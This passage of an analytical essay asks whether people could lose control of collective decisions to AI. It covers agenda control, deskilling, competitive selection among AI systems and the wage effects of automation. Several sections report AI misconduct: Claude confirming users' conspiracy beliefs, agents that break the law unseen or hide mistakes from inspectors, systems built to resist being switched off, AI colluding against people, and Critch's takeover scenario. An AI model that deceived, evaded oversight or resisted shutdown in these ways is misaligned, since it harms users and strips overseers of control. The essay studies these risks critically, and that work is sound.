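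Four members of a disciplined party would have the same power as the machine bloc. But parties need whips and bargains to hold together, whereas copies of one AI model may vote alike without any agreement. The measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it overstates the loss for humans who usually agree with one another. If the machines faithfully voted as their users wished, the users would hold part of the bloc's power.

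### Why agenda control escapes the measure

Suppose instead that all nine members are human, and that an AI assistant reads 200 proposals and passes three on to them. Each member still has a 27.3% chance of being decisive in each vote, as before. The measure covers only votes on the proposals that reach the members, so it does not reflect the AI's removal of the other 197.

An agenda-setter can have great power even without hiding anything. Suppose three members of a nine-member committee rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Six members then prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. If the committee votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, whichever option enters last will win. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. The assistant that sets the order of the votes therefore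 picks the winner, although all nine members see every option, vote honestly and have equal power.

Cycles of this kind are hard to design away. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains why in its proof of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The theorem covers rules that rank three or more options, follow any unanimous preference, and order each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two. Under any such rule, whenever a group splits in two, exactly one of the parts is decisive. If the decisive part splits again, one of its parts is decisive, and in a finite group repeated splitting leaves one decisive person, a dictator. Majority rule meets the two conditions on preferences and avoids having a dictator only because it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Such a cycle gives the agenda-setter a chance to steer the outcome.

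Agenda control is much older than AI. Civil servants draft the options for ministers, and committee chairs decide what comes to a vote. A minister who distrusts a shortlist can ask another department for a second one, but this protection weakens if every department uses the same AI system. Boudreaux believes that once AI has shaped all the options people see, "humans would no longer be in charge". That seems too strong, because people who can reject a shortlist and explain what was wrong with it still have a good deal of control, although they would need some idea of what was missing.

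An organisation should be able to measure this by having people search a sample of the original material unaided and counting how often the option they liked best was missing from the machine's shortlist. This would take a lot of time, which the organisation had hoped to save by using the machine.

### Low influence and permanent loss

The end state in RAND's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, such as the bloc with five of the nine seats. Under the committee's own rules, only that bloc could then vote to change the rules. The definition does not require the coalition to include machines, and a single human dictator would also satisfy it. Whether the end state matches the passenger claim depends on who is in the coalition.

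Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to return from it. AIs in control would have to choose to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to take it. And once AIs were part of many decision-making structures, removing them would be costly and complicated. The first reason follows from the model, but the others are predictions about society that evidence could disprove.

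*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. *H*<sub>agency</sub> is the influence people have at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). *Q*<sub>agency</sub> is the probability, once a hazardous process has begun, that people will avoid losing their influence permanently. A country under military occupation may have very little influence over its own affairs but a good chance of regaining it. If officials in a prosperous country still overrule machines every day but nobody is being trained to replace them, the country has high influence but a falling chance of keeping it.

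Voting power is at best a rough estimate of *H*. It provides little information about *Q*, and the paper stresses that a low value of either does not prove that people have passed a point of no return. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent must also explain why every realistic way back has closed. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so for now they help to sort arguments rather than produce numbers. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which would bear on *Q*. A hospital could do this by switching off its AI system for a week.

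### What an override rate can show

Boudreaux would look for warning signs in trends rather than single events. He asks how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many.

Time is perhaps the simplest of these to interpret. *AI as Strategist* (2026) reports experiments suggesting that AI agents could come to make dozens of strategic moves a day, and it warns that people may become "helpless observers" of strategy at machine speed. An official's approval means very little if she has 40 seconds to approve a move she would need an hour to understand.

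The override rate is harder to interpret. If a machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, even a reviewer who catches every mistake should override it less often, so a falling rate may reflect better machines rather than less careful reviewers. A high rate can also reflect poor review. Suppose a machine gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and a reviewer who cannot tell which are wrong overrides ten at random. On average, she corrects one mistake and introduces nine, leaving 82 right. An auditor could learn more by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

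Experiments suggest that unhelpful overrides are common. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the machine, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the machine was better. Teams also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions. The experiments used systems now several years old, so the averages may no longer hold, but the pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep people in charge by having them review machine decisions. As machines improve, reviewers will make the results worse on more tasks, and an employer will have a reason to remove them even before facing pressure from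 competitors.

### Skill after AI assistance

A reviewer can catch errors only if she can still do the work herself. Colonoscopy has become the main test of whether people keep this ability, because doctors perform the same procedure many times and clinics record the results. A doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

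*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a relative drop of about a fifth. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had not expected such a large and consistent fall, and that each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

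The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. If the centres tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, for instance, the remaining patients would have fewer adenomas, and the detection rate would fall without any loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling and treats this one as an early signal.

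A Norwegian trial has since tested the question with a better design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure related to the Polish study's but not the same.

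| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. They found polyps at a higher rate after its removal than at the start because the mix of doctors had changed. The three who had found polyps least often at the start performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the rise almost disappeared. They had expected the doctors to learn from the AI and keep the improvement, but the improvement did not last. Neither group got worse. For the experienced doctors, AI made no significant difference in any phase.

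The trial is small, so its estimates are imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. A moderate decline is possible, but one as steep as the central Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely for these doctors, although the Polish doctors may have come to rely on AI more heavily. Together the two studies make it doubtful that a period of AI use always damages expert skill. Neither study covers doctors who train with AI from their first day and never learn to work without it, though this group may matter most in the long run.

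The benefits of assistance are better established than the harm. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that, in several randomised trials, doctors detected more growths while using AI, especially very small ones, though it is not yet clear that this saves lives. Boudreaux says AI has increased his own agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations he never thought he could make. He sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

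Losing a skill would matter for the passenger claim if people needed it again, but so many had stopped learning at once that no one was left to teach it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could happen. A good decision in the model combines general knowledge that a community shares with knowledge of one's own situation. People who make an effort to learn help themselves and also add to the shared stock. Agentic AI, which acts on a person's behalf, gives them less reason to make the effort, so the stock can shrink even while each person gets better advice. MIT Stone Center, summarizing the model, explains that modestly accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate agentic AI does more harm than good. Shared knowledge in the model must also stay above a threshold to sustain itself.

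Park, Kim and Han (2026) find a similar threshold with a different model in *The enrichment paradox*. Their model tracks how much people can do and how much they delegate. It assumes that learning requires practice and some existing capability, and that people forget what they do not use. Delegation then reduces practice, which reduces capability, which makes further delegation more attractive. They calibrate the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and find a critical point beyond which dependence becomes irreversible. Much of this result probably depends on the assumption that learning requires existing capability. People learn skills that no one around them has, from books and by trial and error, though it can take a long time. Both models describe a possible mechanism, but neither provides evidence that any society is near its threshold.

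### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Doctors can lose some skill at finding polyps without losing control of their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this distinction with a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but can still go where she wants using satellite navigation. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Someone who cares about a forest but is short of time might ask an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment fails to express her view, she is disempowered in this sense, even though she could have written a better one.

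Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They and their colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. No researcher read users' conversations without permission.

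Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that people were conspiring against them. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, and under 1% for software development.

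Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that potential distortions had become real, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted to romantic partners or relatives, and afterwards wrote things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and went on believing them.

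The researchers think these rates are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But the rates could also be too high. The rating model came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level error could confuse "moderate" with "severe". Because severe cases are so rare, even a few errors could change the rates a lot. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the rate for severe belief distortion.

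Two other results are more worrying than the rates. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Developers often train models on such approval, so they could end up training models to take over people's judgment. Among conversations that users submitted with feedback, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The models had changed, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed too.

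All this concerns individuals, most of them making private decisions, whereas the passenger claim is mainly about what people can do together. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two may be linked. Before AI competes with people on its own, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people who work without it. If those teams are more productive but their output reflects their members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing it. Their data does not test this idea because it contains only conversations between Claude and its users, not what became of the work.

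### Expert opinion and Anthropic's own research

There is more opinion than measurement on collective agency. In 2023 the Pew Research Center and Elon University published a canvassing of 540 technology experts. Of these, 56% expected that by 2035 smart machines would not be designed to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions about their lives, and 44% expected that they would. In 2026 Elon asked how people and societies can remain resilient as AI changes them. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays* collects the answers. Many contributors to its second chapter urged the leaders of institutions to reinvent them quickly. In a January essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), one expert saw "a very high risk that AI will significantly reduce human agency", partly by influencing what people believe.

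These canvassings are not random samples, because the organisers choose whom to invite, and people with strong views are probably more likely to answer. In 2026 the organisers also asked what "new vulnerabilities" might arise, which invites worried replies. The essays are useful for their arguments, but their number is weak evidence of how likely the outcome is.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure, so it depends partly on AI systems' judgment of what AI systems did, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

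If the figure is accurate, it shows the last of Boudreaux's warning signs, the scope of a system's authority, growing very fast in one unusual company. It does not mean that Claude makes a quarter of Anthropic's decisions. To judge how much control the supervisors keep, one would also need to know how often they change the direction of the work and who proposes the projects. If Claude began proposing them, Anthropic's managers could still approve every project themselves, but they would be choosing from a list that Claude had written.

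## How competition and selection could remove people from control

A company that did not want to choose from its AI system's list could go back to writing its own, if it could survive working more slowly than its rivals. Cade expected nations to face this pressure to keep up, and *Superintelligence Strategy* describes it among firms. Other writers treat it as a case of natural selection. They argue that organisations that kept people in charge would grow more slowly than those that did not, so people could lose control even if no person or machine wanted that.

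### What selection requires

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks points out that these conditions don't depend on genes, and he uses web browsers as an example. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to remove, but people still left it as it failed to keep up with newer websites. Chrome spread instead, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same underlying technology.

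AI systems meet the conditions easily. Developers make many versions and base new ones on old ones, and customers use some far more than others. A developer can also copy a model exactly, so AI systems can inherit traits more faithfully than animals do. Firms meet the conditions less well, because a new chief executive can change a firm's habits in a year. States meet them least well, because there are only about 200 and they seldom collapse or give rise to new ones. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, discussing work by Yohay Carmel, acknowledges that people may depend on one another more than ever, but says this does not make a society able to reproduce. Selection among states would have to work mainly through growth, conquest and imitation.

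Selection can exist but be too weak to matter. Hendrycks accepts that its strength is the open question. He expects it to be strong if AI systems change quickly, there are many kinds of them, and firms or countries compete fiercely.

### From one percent to half

A simple model shows how much depends on that strength. Suppose machine-run firms grow at a rate *m* each year and human-run firms at a rate *h*. The odds, meaning the size of the machine-run sector divided by the size of the human-run sector, then multiply each year by the ratio of the two growth factors:

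odds after *t* years = starting odds × ((1 + *m*) / (1 + *h*))<sup>*t*</sup>

If machine-run firms start with 1% of the total, their sector must grow 99-fold relative to the rest before the two are equal. If it grows 15% a year and the rest grows 5%, the ratio of the first to the second rises by about 9.5% a year.

| Growth of machine-run firms | Growth of human-run firms | Years from 1% to half | Years from 1% to 99% |
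|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | about 485 | about 970 |
| 15% | 5% | about 50 | about 100 |
| 50% | 5% | about 13 | about 26 |

Human-run firms never shrink in this model. In the 15% case, they have grown to about 12 times their original size by the time their share has fallen to half of the total, so the people running them might feel that things were going very well.

The model leaves out much that could slow or speed up the change. Governments could regulate or tax machine-run firms. Some customers would pay more for a school or clinic run by people. People also choose which AI systems to copy, and they might refuse to copy those that take decisions away from them. No sector can grow at 50% a year for long without enough materials, energy and buyers. But human-run firms could switch to machine management when they saw their rivals pulling ahead, which would make the change faster than the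 table suggests. The table also measures only size, so it doesn't show whether the owners of a machine-run firm could still direct it.

### Bostrom's case against trusting evolution

Nick Bostrom wrote about this kind of competition nearly two decades before Hendrycks. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably go on leading somewhere good because it has produced minds, language and prosperity so far.

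Bostrom objects that the progress may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it died out before intelligent observers evolved. Observers on the remaining planets would look back on a long record of success, just as people do on Earth. People should expect to see such a record whether life's prospects are good or terrible, so they cannot use it to judge those prospects. He puts more weight on a second objection, that even a reliable trend can end.

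Bostrom gives two scenarios in which competition and selection remove people from control. Both involve uploads, which are people whose minds run on computers after a detailed scan of their brains. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads find it cheaper to buy abilities than to have their own. An upload might rent arithmetic when she does her accounts, then language, and eventually a module that makes her personal decisions. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, lose ground to the rest. The economy could end up full of brilliant structures, none of them conscious, which Bostrom describes as "an uninhabited society". He objects because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth, not because machines would have replaced biological humans.

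In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the workers are still conscious, but friendship, games, art and parenting no longer help anyone compete. The minds that spread are those that do dull work without stopping.

Bostrom thinks the combination of leisure and rising incomes that can make these scenarios seem far-fetched today may be temporary. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for a long time, partly because people do not try to have as many descendants as possible and partly because children take many years to grow up. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and a population of uploads might double in days. No economy could keep up with that, and incomes would fall until most uploads could no longer afford to make copies. Spreading through space at the speed of light would not help for long, because a population that keeps doubling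 would outgrow the resources it reached.

Evolution has preserved many things that look useless, such as the peacock's tail and perhaps human music. A common explanation is that they are hard-to-fake signals, since only a healthy peacock can grow such a tail. Bostrom doubts that the need for signaling would preserve the things people value. Uploaded minds would not need to attract mates, and an auditor might inspect a mind directly, using far fewer resources than showing off would. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, and he cites Kwakiutl chiefs who competed for prestige by destroying their own wealth.

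People could lose this competition in two ways. They could run out of resources and die out, as species often do. Or they could survive as passengers, perhaps with no fall in their numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom counts this second outcome as a disaster too, because the fastest growers would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

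All of this is speculation. Nobody has uploaded a human mind, and Bostrom does not claim that either scenario is likely. His argument is strong enough to replace confidence in progress with uncertainty, which is his aim.

### A tax that every country would have to levy

Bostrom considers two remedies. The first is to stop the unwanted kinds of mind from arising. Careful checking could prevent copying errors, but minds also change as they learn, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make as many copies of themselves as possible. He therefore prefers the second remedy, which is to change which kinds of mind do best. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize the kinds of mind it wanted to preserve.

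In the growth model, a yearly levy of 8.7% on the size of machine-run firms would cut their growth from 15% to 5% and keep their share constant. If they grew at 50%, the levy would have to be 30%.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people could manage without such a policy by spending their own money on the lives they value. The faster growers might rob everyone else, or lobby for laws that had the same effect. Later generations might not share their ancestors' values. And each person would be tempted to let others pay for preserving human ways of life.

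A country that imposed the tax alone would fall behind the others, and selection would start again among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that everyone enforced. The definition is broad enough that a lasting treaty among the few countries able to build advanced AI might qualify.

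A singleton could also cause the loss of control it is supposed to prevent. Everyone would be a passenger if it were a machine, and nearly everyone would be if it were a dictator. Bostrom admits that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he does not call for building one now.

### Hendrycks on selfish machines

The competitors in Bostrom's scenario are mostly uploaded humans. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to AI systems and argues that the most influential ones will probably be selfish. He uses "selfish" as biologists do, to mean behaviour that spreads one's own information at the expense of others, whatever the intention. One of his examples is a parasitic fluke that takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

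In his main story, companies give AI agents goals along with rules such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has every option the law-abiding agent has, plus some profitable illegal ones, so it earns more and other companies adopt it. Selection can also work in less dramatic ways. A system that is inconvenient to switch off because it is entangled in daily operations will probably last longer than one that is easy to switch off. A system that only appears useful can spread as fast as one that is useful if customers cannot tell the difference.

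Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence. Engineers could read the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later systems learned from data and performed far better, but nobody fully understands how they work. Developers accepted this loss of understanding because they wanted the performance. People gave up one safety property in this case, but they might not give up others so readily. A bank, for example, has good reasons not to buy an agent that might break the law on its behalf.

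The definition of selfishness is also very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that they understand less well, even though it might be doing exactly what its users asked. By this standard, a dishwasher that replaces kitchen staff is selfish, though nobody expects it to harm people. Selfishness in this sense therefore doesn't establish Hendrycks's claim that AI systems will have no motivation to cooperate with people. The passenger claim doesn't depend on motivation, because a system that spreads by taking over human roles removes people from control whatever its motives are.

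People often cooperate because they can return favours or because they are related. Hendrycks expects these mechanisms to help AI systems cooperate with one another, but not with people, who would have little to offer them and little in common with them. The institution he places most hope in is an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would band together against any system that tried to seize power, and would in effect domesticate the rest. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, or if its members colluded against people. He thinks preventing collusion would require the group to keep needing people in some way. He compares this to coral, which shelters algae and receives up to 90% of the organic material they make from sunlight. It is hard to think of anything comparable that people could offer a superintelligence.

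### Critch's automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which no single machine needs to be selfish. Technology companies start selling software that helps managers make more profitable decisions, and the managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that do not use it fall behind, and the most automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other in materials, construction and utilities. Once some of them can make almost anything with robots, they form what Critch calls a "production web", which can run without outside help, and the human staff leave with generous retirement packages.

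For a while life is very good. The web sells goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to bring a competition case against it, since such cases depend mainly on showing harm to consumers. Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot shut it down. Eventually it uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need to live.

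Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose significance. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Stopping one company would likewise do little to change the outcome. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as give each system better goals.

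The story's weak point is the step from serving people to ignoring them. If each company's software did what the owners wanted, it would warn them that the water was running out, and they would presumably want it to stop. Critch's companies got their goals from training in the early days, and nobody fully understands those goals, so the story assumes some failure of alignment from the start. But competition could make even a small failure worse. A company whose board corrects its software every week will be slower than one whose board does so once a year. Each board might therefore tell its own software to hurry, even if it wished that all the companies would slow down.

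Critch's ending also probably overstates how much keeping people alive would slow an economy's growth. Suppose two economies start at equal size and one grows at 5% a year, while the other gives up a hundredth of that growth to support its people and grows at 4.95%. The slower economy would take about 9,600 years to fall to 1% of the combined total. Now suppose that keeping people in charge means waiting for human approval at every important step, which cuts growth from 15% to 5%. The same decline would take about 50 years. Competition may therefore press a rich machine economy hard to stop consulting people but only slightly to stop feeding them. People would then become passengers long before competition killed them, provided that the machines, or whoever set their goals, wanted to keep people alive at all.

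### Humans and AI as one organism

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in a 2025 article that competition might instead join people and machines together. Bownds (2025) reproduces the article's opening in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*. They start from the major transitions in the history of life, in which organisms that had lived separately became parts of a larger whole, as when single cells formed animals and solitary insects formed colonies. Their closest parallel is the complex cell, which arose when two ancient microbes combined, after which selection acted on the combination.

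Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system spread through the world's institutions, advising people and learning from them. It would last without copying itself, because it was good at fitting in and coordinating people. As people and the system came to depend on each other, selection might begin to act on the two together.

One of the ancient microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of a cell's energy. Its descendants live in nearly every human cell, so it has been very successful by the standards of natural selection. But it has lost most of its genes and cannot live alone. According to a press release on idw, a German science news service, "many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy". People who became parts of a larger individual would probably be passengers in much the same way, although the machines would also have lost their independence.

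A single worldwide system could not evolve by competition because it would have no rivals of its kind. Bownds reads the proposal as competition between different cultures, each combined with its own AI, which would provide those rivals. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, earlier suggested a smaller unit, a person with an AI device. If parents passed on their device's algorithms along with their genes, children would inherit both, and combinations that worked well could become more common. But a human generation lasts about 25 years, and by then the parents' algorithms might be as outdated as a 25-year-old computer is today.

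Rainey has since argued that biologists may overlook some transitions because a new part can begin as a tool. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, he does not predict that humans and AI will merge. For that to happen, combinations of the two would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, which dependence alone does not achieve. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a combination could be one individual for the purposes of evolution without having one mind, so there might be no human or machine in control of it.

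Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist, asks how AI might change people who remain separate from it. In Daily Maverick (2025), he compares the growing variety of AI systems to the microbes, plants and animals in an ecosystem. AI systems could alter people's surroundings, and so alter which people have more children. Neuroscience News lists brain size, attention span and personality among the traits that might change, and adds that in the near term AI may affect culture more than genes. Brooks calls predicting evolution "a mug's game" in the Worldcrunch version of his article.

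Any genetic change would be slow. Breeders estimate the change in a trait per generation by multiplying its heritability by the difference between the parents' average and the population's average. Suppose a personality trait has a heritability of 0.3, and parents, weighted by their number of children, score 0.05 standard deviations above average. The trait would then rise by 0.015 standard deviations per generation, and a rise of one full standard deviation would take about 1,700 years. People could become passengers long before their genes had changed noticeably. If they then lived among machines for thousands of years, that would be long enough for life with the machines to change them genetically, whether or not anyone intended it.

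### Whether people could act as breeders

For now, people decide which AI systems to build, buy and copy, much as farmers decide which animals to breed. If Butler was right that usefulness to people shapes machines, this selection should make AI systems more helpful and obedient over time, as it made dogs friendlier than wolves. Hendrycks allows that people might always control which AI systems are fittest, but thinks this is unlikely by default.

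Breeders can select only for what they can detect. Hendrycks retells a story from 1908 about a dog in Paris that rescued a child from the Seine and received a steak. The dog rescued several more children before people realised that it was pushing them in. A better-documented case comes from Asia, where farmers have weeded rice fields by hand for centuries. They pulled up the barnyard grass they could recognise, and a form whose seedlings look like rice now grows there. People who delete AI systems that misbehave could likewise end up with systems that misbehave in ways nobody notices. Claude's users approved of potentially disempowering conversations, which suggests that people already reward some of the wrong traits.

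Developers don't have to catch every agent that hides its mistakes to stop such agents from spreading, but they have to catch enough of them. Suppose users copy agents that hide their mistakes 20% more often than they copy honest ones, and after each round of copying developers find and correct one in ten of the agents that hide mistakes. If there are any such agents to begin with, their share of all agents will settle at 40%. If developers catch only one in twenty, it will settle at 70%, and if they catch more than one in six, it will fall towards zero. Inspection can therefore counteract selection, as long as inspectors improve as quickly as agents get better at fooling them. They must also inspect every round, which would be hard if a new generation appeared every hour.

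Competition between breeders can also leave no one in control of where breeding goes, even though breeders control the animals. Modern meat chickens grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s, and many have trouble carrying their own weight. Farmers could see this, but each still needed birds that grew as fast as the neighbours' birds. AI companies could be in the same position if customers prefer faster, more independent models. Each company would choose its models carefully, but all of them would build models that left people less to decide. Governments can change what breeders compete on, as they have with animal welfare laws, but a farmer under strict rules may lose sales to farmers in countries without them. This is Bostrom's problem on a smaller scale.

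Domestication also depends on who chooses the parents. Sheep don't choose which sheep breed next, but AI systems already help develop their successors, as Claude does at Anthropic. People remain the breeders as long as they can refuse a new model for their own reasons and withstand the consequences. If they come to rely on one AI system to judge which others are worth copying, that system's criteria will determine which traits spread.

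## Whether ownership would keep people in charge

People can refuse to copy an AI system largely because they own the AI companies and buy their products. If machines did nearly all the work, people might still direct the economy as owners and customers. But most people get their money from wages, so this would depend largely on how machines affected wages.

### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

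Economists have a standard answer to the fear that machines better at everything would leave people with nothing to sell. A person who is worse at every task still has a comparative advantage in the tasks where she is least far behind. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or answer 200 letters, while a person can write one report or answer ten letters. The AI system gives up half a report for each letter it answers, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. If she answers ten letters and the system's owner gives her three reports in return, she gets three reports instead of the one she could have written. The owner gives up three reports instead of the five the system could have written in the time it would need to answer those letters.

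The argument shows that both sides can gain, but her wage may still be too low to live on. The machine could answer those ten letters in three minutes, so its owner will never pay more for an hour of her work than for three minutes of machine time. If machine time costs $40 an hour, her wage cannot rise above $2 an hour. If that price halves every two years, the most she could earn after ten years is about 6 cents an hour. An employer who paid her 5 cents would still gain, unless supervising her cost more than the cent he saved.

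Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a popular version of the argument in which people are like ants compared to a superintelligence. The machine has better things to do than the ants' work, so it might pay them to do it, but that doesn't mean it would pay them much.

A wage of 6 cents would cause no hardship if all prices fell as fast as the price of computing, but food and housing need land, energy and materials, which a growing machine economy would also bid for. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) quote Matthew Barnett's estimate that wages have roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125. He calls these figures guesses, and they rest on judgment rather than measurement.

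The ceiling applies only where the buyer accepts a machine's work as a substitute. Sports fans watch people run although cars are faster, and a country might insist on human judges. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call work that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of it could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Drago and Laine reply that someone still has to pay for this work. Most parents would want a human teacher, but the school needs funding from people or governments with money to spend.

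### Wages before full automation

Korinek and Suh divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. A rising threshold separates the tasks machines can do from those that still require people. A task's output equals the machines plus the workers assigned to it if the task is below the threshold, and the workers alone if it is above. The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

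Suppose that, in a small version of the model, the economy has one unit of labour and three of machines, and a worker and a machine are equally good at any task both can do. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
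| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

Automation raises wages at first because it frees workers for the tasks that only they can do. Later, wages fall as too many workers crowd into too few tasks. Once machines do 75% of the essential tasks, a worker earns no more than a machine, even though people still do the rest.

More machines would raise the wage for a while. With nine units of machines instead of three, the wage at 75% automation would be 4 rather than 1, because labour would be scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. But once machines can do every task, the wage in the example is 1 however many machines there are.

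Their four scenarios differ mainly in how hard the hardest human tasks are. In "business as usual", difficulty has no upper limit and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, so wages rise forever. In the two AGI scenarios there is a limit, which machines reach after 20 years in one and five in the other. Output then grows about ten times as fast as in business as usual, but wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, AI takes over many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages also collapse, but recover once enough capital has accumulated.

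Nobody has measured whether human work has such a limit. Korinek and Suh consider one because the human brain has finite computing capacity, which seems right but isn't enough to establish the limit. They also assume the speed of automation, so their scenarios show what would follow from a given speed but don't predict which speed to expect.

### Work that nobody would miss

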